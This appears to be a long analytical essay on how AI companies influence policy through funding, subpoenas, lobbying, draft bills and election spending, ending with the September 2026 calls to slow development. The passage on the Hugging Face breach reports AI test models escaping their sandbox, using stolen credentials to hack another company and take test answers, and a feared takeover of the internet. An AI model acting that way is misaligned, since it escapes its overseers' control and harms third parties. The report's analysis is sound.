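Teachers' unions can give AI companies access to classrooms. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million in money and technical help, and Anthropic $500,000. The union gained free training for its members and a say in how schools use AI, while the companies could introduce their products to hundreds of thousands of teachers. The union still later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside groups that campaign for a pause. But the academy may have influenced its views on AI in schools, which matter more to the companies' sales.

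Churches focus more on the moral case for limiting AI than on AI products. In 2020 Microsoft and IBM joined a Vatican academy in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which sets out principles such as transparency and impartiality. Signing associated the companies with a respected moral authority and gave the Vatican a way to raise its concerns with executives. The principles were voluntary, so neither company faced a penalty for ignoring them.

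### Coalitions and grants

In early 2026 public-relations firms began emailing child-safety groups to ask them to support the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The firms did not disclose in the emails that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, reports that the coalition's website did not mention OpenAI either. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the child-safety act, but how much the coalition received is unclear.

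At least two groups withdrew when they learned who was paying. One non-profit leader told the Standard that it was "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, found out before joining and refused, saying he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules. A summary by Mysterium VPN, a software company, adds that a flyer disclosed the funding in small print. Small print may satisfy a legal requirement, but it is little use to a busy charity deciding whether to join.

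Some coverage overstated the case. Wilkins's headline, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, suggests that OpenAI secretly paid for the groups' own work, but the article describes requests for endorsements. Gizmodo also pointed out that Altman heads an age-verification company, which might profit from mandatory age checks. Adam's Law gives that suspicion little support, because it directs chatbot companies to use an age signal that another California law already requires.

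The secrecy was misleading because the coalition's value depended on appearing independent. Local television reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A viewer would have assumed that the coalition already existed and had decided to accept OpenAI. The coalition's policies were fairly uncontroversial, so many of the same groups might have endorsed them even if the first email had named the funder.

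OpenAI has also given money openly. Its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced a November 2026 pledge of $2 million to an international network that studies AI's effects on children. Because the pledge is public, readers of the network's findings can take the funding into account.

In April 2025, while OpenAI was trying to free its business from the control of its non-profit parent, it appointed outside advisers to suggest what the non-profit should do. Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* that the company needed to strengthen support for the plan at the time. The San Francisco Foundation and more than 50 other organisations had petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and attributed the change to talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general.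 The petition is therefore one of the better examples of civil society influencing a company, although former employees and Elon Musk had also opposed the plan.

That September, before the attorneys general had approved the revised plan, OpenAI invited non-profits to apply to a $50 million fund. It eventually gave $40.5 million to 208 of them. A charity considering whether to criticise the restructuring therefore knew the company might soon give it a grant. There is no public evidence that any group stayed silent for that reason, but one that did would be unlikely to announce it. The concern has continued because nearly the same people govern the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The foundation also has no legal duty to give away a minimum share of its assets each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

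### OpenAI's subpoenas

During the same months, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from some of its critics. In early August 2025, it served two subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode. One was addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin later wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to the door at dinner time. Among other things, the company wanted all of his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies that Encode supported. The blogger thezvi quotes this account at length in *OpenAI #15*.

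OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to an NBC News report reproduced in San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. He added that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that deputies routinely deliver subpoenas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments to align the bill with other standards.

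OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups it subpoenaed, had once taken a large gift from him, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. The demand for Encode's messages about SB 53 is harder to justify, because they would reveal how Encode lobbied for a law, not who funded it. The Midas Project, a small watchdog that also received a subpoena, said it had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, also said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A legal demand that is routine for a large company can threaten a tiny organisation's survival, whatever the company intended.

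The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Calvin waited until after the signing to describe them publicly, to avoid distracting from the bill.

### A letter to Congress after the Hugging Face breach

Encode and the Future of Life Institute continued to criticise OpenAI. On 31 July 2026, ten days after news of the breach broke, both signed *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen. About 40 organisations joined Public Citizen, and more than a dozen of them work on climate or the environment, which shows that opposition to AI companies had spread beyond AI specialists.

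The signatories asked Congress to open an investigation immediately and consider legally binding safeguards. They argued that OpenAI had designed the test, set the model's objective and chosen the protections, yet failed to notice the intrusion for a week. They welcomed a new industry alliance on AI security as a sign that companies recognised the danger, but pointed out that it could not compel anyone to take part. They also wanted states to keep the power to adopt stronger protections.

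Some officials did act. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, lists an investigation by California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission's October demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI asked Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. Nothing links these steps to Public Citizen's letter, and the breach alone gave officials reason to act.

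### Whether groups can take money and stay independent

Funding can influence a group even if the funder never asks for anything. Staff who need a grant renewed may soften a report, choose a safer subject or ask for less in a negotiation, and outsiders would probably never know. Companies can also fund groups that already agree with them, which makes one side of a debate louder without changing anybody's mind.

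Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. But in written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), its AI specialist Robbie Torney told senators that families need information from "sources without financial stakes in promoting AI adoption".

Despite OpenAI's funding, Common Sense called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" on 7 October 2026 and urged the company to restrict the chatbot to adults. It found that alerts meant to tell parents about a risk of suicide did not work as intended. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The review is good evidence that Common Sense can criticise a funder in public, but weaker evidence about how it acts in private negotiations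 such as those over the ballot measure. A concession there could reflect either the funding or an honest judgement about what voters would pass.

Defenders of company funding say that disclosure and a mix of funders can protect a group. Disclosure lets the audience decide how much to discount what the group says. A mix of funders makes it easier for the group to risk offending one of them. If a charity with a budget of $10 million gets 5% of it from an AI company, losing the grant might mean cutting a few jobs, but if it gets 60%, the charity might have to close. A mix offers less protection if all the funders are AI companies that want the same law. OpenAI's child-safety coalition had neither protection, since OpenAI was its only funder and many of the groups it approached did not know that.

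Funding from donors worried about existential risk raises similar questions. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It is one of several non-profits that fund the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. It also played a large part in creating the Horizon Institute, which paid for fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Readers and voters may be as unaware of this funding as the child-safety groups were of OpenAI's role. Having several donors also does little to guard against an assumption they all share, such as that extinction deserves more attention than discrimination.

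Unlike a company, a foundation does not usually profit from the laws its grantees support. But the distinction is not always clear, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Conviction can bias research even without a profit motive, because an organisation that exists to prevent extinction would find it hard to conclude that the risk is small.

The Future of Life Institute has depended even more on individual donors. Besides Musk's gift, it received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Donors have less influence over money they have already given than over a grant that must be renewed each year, so one large gift may leave a group freer than several small ones. In July 2025 the institute gave Musk's company xAI a D for safety, lower than the grades it gave OpenAI and Anthropic.

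## Public warnings compared with lobbying

A chief executive can warn of catastrophe in an interview without accepting any limits on the company. When lawmakers propose a bill, the company has to decide which limits it would accept, and outsiders can sometimes compare that decision with the warning.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

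The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose complying with a licence costs $5 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, while one with $10 million would pay half.

Other critics think the warnings are advertising. Some suspect that companies support a mild law so that legislators will not pass a strict one. Each motive predicts different conduct:

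| If a company mainly wants | It would support | It would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from competitors | Licences and fixed costs for every developer | Exemptions for small developers |
| Publicity | General statements about danger | Rules that delay or restrict its own products |
| A mild law instead of a strict one | Light federal duties that override state laws | Strict state laws and powers to stop a release |
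| Less risk of catastrophe | Rules that bind it even without a competitive gain | Loopholes, including ones it could use |

A company can have several of these motives at once, and support for a rule that burdens it little is consistent with most of them. Positions that disadvantage the company and requests it did not expect the public to see are therefore better evidence of its motives.

Scholars disagree about how likely regulatory capture is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise seek it from those companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also predicts that many other groups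 whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, would put pressure on an AI regulator.

Dario Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a long post in December 2026, which 凤凰网科技 published in Chinese translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He had read economic research on capture while working on a California bill, and accepted that it happens in some industries. But he thought the way critics applied the idea to AI regulation made almost no sense.

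### The EU AI Act and three state bills

The final texts differ most in whether a government can stop a dangerous model:

| Text | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw it |
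| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those that spent over $100 million training a model | Safety plan, shutdown controls, yearly outside audits | A court order, if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million | Published safety plan, incident reports | None, but fines of up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | None, but fines of up to $3 million |

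In Europe, companies first tried to avoid strict duties under the EU's AI Act. Sam Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation by 2023, but in 2022 OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine obtained. Google and Microsoft also argued that the burden should fall on whoever used a general-purpose model in risky ways. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, then withdrew the remark within days.

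The companies got part of what they wanted. The final act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it gives their developers separate duties. France, Germany and Italy made a late attempt to replace those duties with voluntary codes, and smaller European developers such as Mistral supported it. So some challengers did fear the burden of regulation, which fits Sacks's argument. But OpenAI and Google had not been trying to impose that burden on them, and the toughest duties apply only to the most powerful models.

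SB 1047 is a better test because it was closer to what executives had said they wanted. It was milder than the licensing Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, yet OpenAI opposed it in an August 2024 letter, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

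In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency from the bill and to bar the state from punishing a developer before any harm had occurred or become imminent. The legislature made several such changes in August. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

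Amodei later described some of what happened in private. He spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted alternative structures for it and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and Amodei phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's support. He believed that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He says an investor threatened Anthropic to try to make it oppose the bill outright.

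If the account is accurate, this is strong evidence that Anthropic wanted more than publicity. But the amendment on enforcement weakened the part of the bill that warnings of catastrophe most support. Punishing a company after a disaster does little good if the harm is irreversible or the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Anthropic defended the amendment by arguing that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe good precautions.

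SB 53 was milder, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law required little change from it and made its competitors publish one too. The endorsement could therefore reflect sincere concern, self-interest or both, but it doesn't fit a plan to crush start-ups, because the revenue threshold exempts them from the main duties, as Anthropic pointed out in its reply to Sacks.

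Some safety advocates complained that Anthropic had settled for too little. Amodei says the company drafted a stronger version, but the bill's sponsors had to compromise to keep at least one other large developer neutral. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had made similar commitments in Europe or to the federal government. This would have reduced duplication but could have weakened California's power to demand more.

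The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53, removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the weaker law and called for federal legislation.

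### Anthropic's draft for Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The leak was valuable because it let outsiders compare the bill with the company's public proposals. Lobbyists often write bill text, and ControlAI also drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly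 Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluation, but only the FRONTIER Act included standards and licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that, without such standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits".

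An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that concern. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a new system that assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors whom the factories chose and paid. Because the system made several changes at once, the result does not isolate the effect of who pays.

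Critics objected even more strongly to the rules for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block one, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was "viscerally angry" about the draft, noted that it did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

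Amodei's defence is that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless and approve too much, whereas one that has to justify its decisions in court will investigate more rigorously. This is a reasonable argument for judicial review, but a court could also review a block after the department had imposed it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) proposed letting the department block a model first because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He took the risk of government abuse seriously, but thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

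The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a frontier AI law in Illinois. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing an Illinois law he calls the strongest in the country. The FRONTIER Act also included a provision to override state laws, but Anthropic's version would have gone further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under it, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress.

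Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's explanations of the draft are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, then wrote that the draft put Anthropic's public framework into legislative language at the request of congressional offices. He promised to revise the preemption clause and reconsider the damage threshold, which Anthropic had taken from California law.

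In December Amodei wrote that the text was not even a first draft of a complete bill, and that he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. He took responsibility for the overly broad preemption clause and for presenting the text like a finished bill. The post drew nearly 1.9 million views and new criticism, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Some readers asked why a private company's chief executive was designing American law, and others suspected him of trying to suppress freely available models that compete with Anthropic's.

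Amodei's explanation makes deliberate deception less likely, but Anthropic still privately offered Congress weaker protection on preemption than its public framework described. Lawmakers who received the text had no way to know that the company's chief executive had not read it. On other points, such as who pays evaluators, the critics say the framework itself was too weak.

### Lobbying totals

Under federal law, companies that lobby Congress or the executive branch must report their spending each quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Each reported about $3 million in 2025. Older technology companies reported far more in 2024, about $24 million for Meta and more than $10 million for Google's parent company, though both also lobby on subjects such as privacy, competition and tax.

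These totals do not show what a company asked for. The reports list subjects and usually bill numbers, but companies do not have to disclose whether they support a bill or which amendments they want. If OpenAI spent $1 million trying to defeat a bill and Anthropic spent $1 million trying to strengthen it, their reports could look identical.

The spending totals also leave out much of the lobbying. Federal reports do not cover lobbying of state legislatures, and a phone call from a chief executive to a governor costs almost nothing. Amodei wrote that each of his newspaper articles had many private efforts behind it that took just as much of his time. Amendment letters, testimony and leaked drafts are therefore better evidence of a company's aims than its spending is.

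### Election spending in 2026

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

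Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs may free up other money for elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave the Public First network $1 million. Amodei counts funding opposition to Leading the Future among Anthropic's political efforts.

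AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The table gives the main results for the two networks in competitive races. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the New York figures come from Stan.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
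| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
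| Alabama's 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado's 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won the general election |

South Carolina has a range because White and Stan reported different counts. New York matters most for the dispute over motives because Bores, a prominent supporter of regulation, had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future defeated him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other legislators may still have learned that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

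Leading the Future then spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White describes spending on likely winners as a way to buy or reward loyalty and improve a network's record.

The election results do not measure the effect of the money. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, so Republicans backed by AI money might have lost anyway. The networks also choose which races to fund, so comparing funded and unfunded candidates would be misleading.

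Election spending shows slightly more about a network's aims than lobbying totals do, because the network has to choose whom to support or attack. But its advertisements may not mention its reasons. For example, Leading the Future attacked Bores over past work at the software company Palantir, and voters could not have inferred its position on the RAISE Act from those advertisements. The money can also be hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

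### How companies influence policy

Campaign money and formal lobbying are only two of the channels through which companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about capture in the United States. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influential and how those companies worked. The experts most often named these channels:

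| Channel | What it involves | Interviews mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Using prestige to make officials defer to the industry | 7 |
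| Media capture | Influencing how journalists cover AI | 7 |

Warnings about catastrophe can work through the first channel, by drawing officials' time away from subjects such as copyright, even if the company never mentions a bill. However, the experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others, whereas Sacks fears rules so heavy that start-ups cannot compete.

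Wei and colleagues recorded experts' judgements and did not measure the effects of lobbying. Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, but this does not show that it influences policy more than funding research does. The study was also small, covered only US policy, and predates most of the bills that now offer a direct test.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can also influence regulators in a less obvious way, by using safety evaluations and alignment techniques to steer them towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Anthropic's draft partly fits this description, because private evaluators would have done the testing without government standards, but the draft would have made that testing compulsory.

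*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses public comments, the written submissions that agencies invite before making a rule. Researchers can compare what each comment requests with the final rule. Yackee and Yackee did this in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules. They found that agencies changed rules in the direction businesses requested, but not in the direction other commenters requested. This is a reason to expect companies to have more influence than critics when agencies write detailed AI rules.

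### The record of each company

**Anthropic** has done the most to support binding rules. It says it pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, and Anthropic's support for it put the company at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Frequent evaluations would cost Anthropic money too, so its support for this proposal is better evidence of sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53.

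In 2024 and 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the government's power to act against a developer before a disaster. Its leaked draft is the best evidence for the suspicion that it would accept a mild federal law in place of stricter state ones. Amodei has since promised to support compulsory audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods during recursive self-improvement, and limits on releasing dangerous models. He also said federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. If Anthropic's next proposal to Congress again overrides stronger state laws, that promise will look much less credible.

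**OpenAI** has a wider gap between its warnings and its conduct. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but the company opposed a milder bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and by 2025 Altman opposed mandatory approval before release. A preference for federal law could explain the opposition to SB 1047, but not Altman's reversal on licensing. This record fits a desire for publicity or light rules better than a plan to exclude competitors. Leading the Future's aims support the same interpretation, though the money came from Brockman and his wife, not from the company. OpenAI's requests to strengthen SB 53 are evidence of a real change, but they came only after the Hugging Face breach.

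**Google** has resisted strict rules fairly consistently, from the EU AI Act to SB 1047 and the Massachusetts proposal. These cases give little support to the accusation that it uses warnings to obtain burdensome regulation. A stronger criticism is that Google has not supported binding limits even though Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

**Meta** is the developer least open to the charge of using fear to obtain regulation. Its longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed warnings of extinction. The company also opposed SB 1047, and it had a commercial reason to do so, since a developer that gives its models away cannot easily control what other people do with them. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

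## The call for a slowdown in September 2026 and what followed

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX (which had absorbed the AI developer xAI) called for slower AI development. By early December their companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, and members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

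The warnings may not have caused all of this. They came after a serious security breach and shortly before an election, when many voters were angry about data centres. Any of these could also have influenced the government.

### How process tracing works

Process tracing, the search for evidence of each step in a causal chain, can also help choose between rival causes. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how conclusive it is. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain possible. For example, if an essay of 12 September led senators to start drafting a bill, they must have started after that date, so an earlier draft would rule the explanation out. Passing the test proves little, because many other things also happened before the bill.

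An email in which a senator credited the essay for a clause would be a "smoking gun". It would come close to proving the essay's influence, but the essay might have mattered even if no such email existed. Most evidence is weaker and, like a company's warning, counts for less the more likely it was to appear anyway.

The evidence on autumn 2026 is mainly dates, officials' stated reasons, and the wording of documents. The stated reasons need the most caution, since politicians may cite a popular reason for a decision and omit an embarrassing one.

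### From the breach to the resignation

Federal officials had begun to restrict frontier models before the breach. Forlini (2026) reported that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company to improve their security before they returned. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a few days in early June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a draft bill. Dario Amodei was already arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

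On 21 July news broke of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, on cybersecurity problems. The models broke out of their closed test environment, found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the test answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

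The breach only partly fits Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and pointed to greater harm to come, but much of the public seems to have learned of it later than policymakers did. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups that summer had not heard of it. At first, people who worked on AI paid much more attention to the breach than voters did.

A week after the news, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told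 Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause.

The breach probably made people more willing to sign a request that some of them already supported. Nolan reported that the breach had alarmed people inside the companies, and the timing is consistent with it having prompted the statement. However, collecting 1,200 signatures at competing companies takes time, so the organisers may have started before 21 July. Anthropic had also written in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI.

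In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and issued a much blunter warning. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building advanced AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger's public agreement made the warning much harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, whereas a company would normally play down such an accusation from a departing employee.

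Politicians responded before Amodei published his essay. Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on superintelligence by 3 September. On 10 September a bipartisan AI safety bill was gaining support in the Senate, and its sponsors could introduce it the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 11 September members of the House were asking Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI. Amodei's essay therefore can't have caused this first surge of interest. Coxon's warning, the breach and the approaching election remain possible causes.

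### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the responses. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through".

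Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its developer's wishes, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

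He did not propose to stop training models. Companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team the same kind of access that employees have, so that the team can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
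2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law would otherwise prevent an agreement.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

In the third step, the easiest measure to agree on would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compared to Cold War limits on missiles, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

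Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and Amodei thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but a delay would add little safety if companies spent it preparing larger training runs instead of doing safety research.

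Competition with China limits how much time American companies can gain by slowing down. Amodei wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, American companies could reach a dangerous level of capability six months later than planned without losing first place. A year's delay would require a lead of at least a year or an agreement with China. The first two steps may therefore gain less time than Amodei hoped unless the third also succeeds.

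### The first responses

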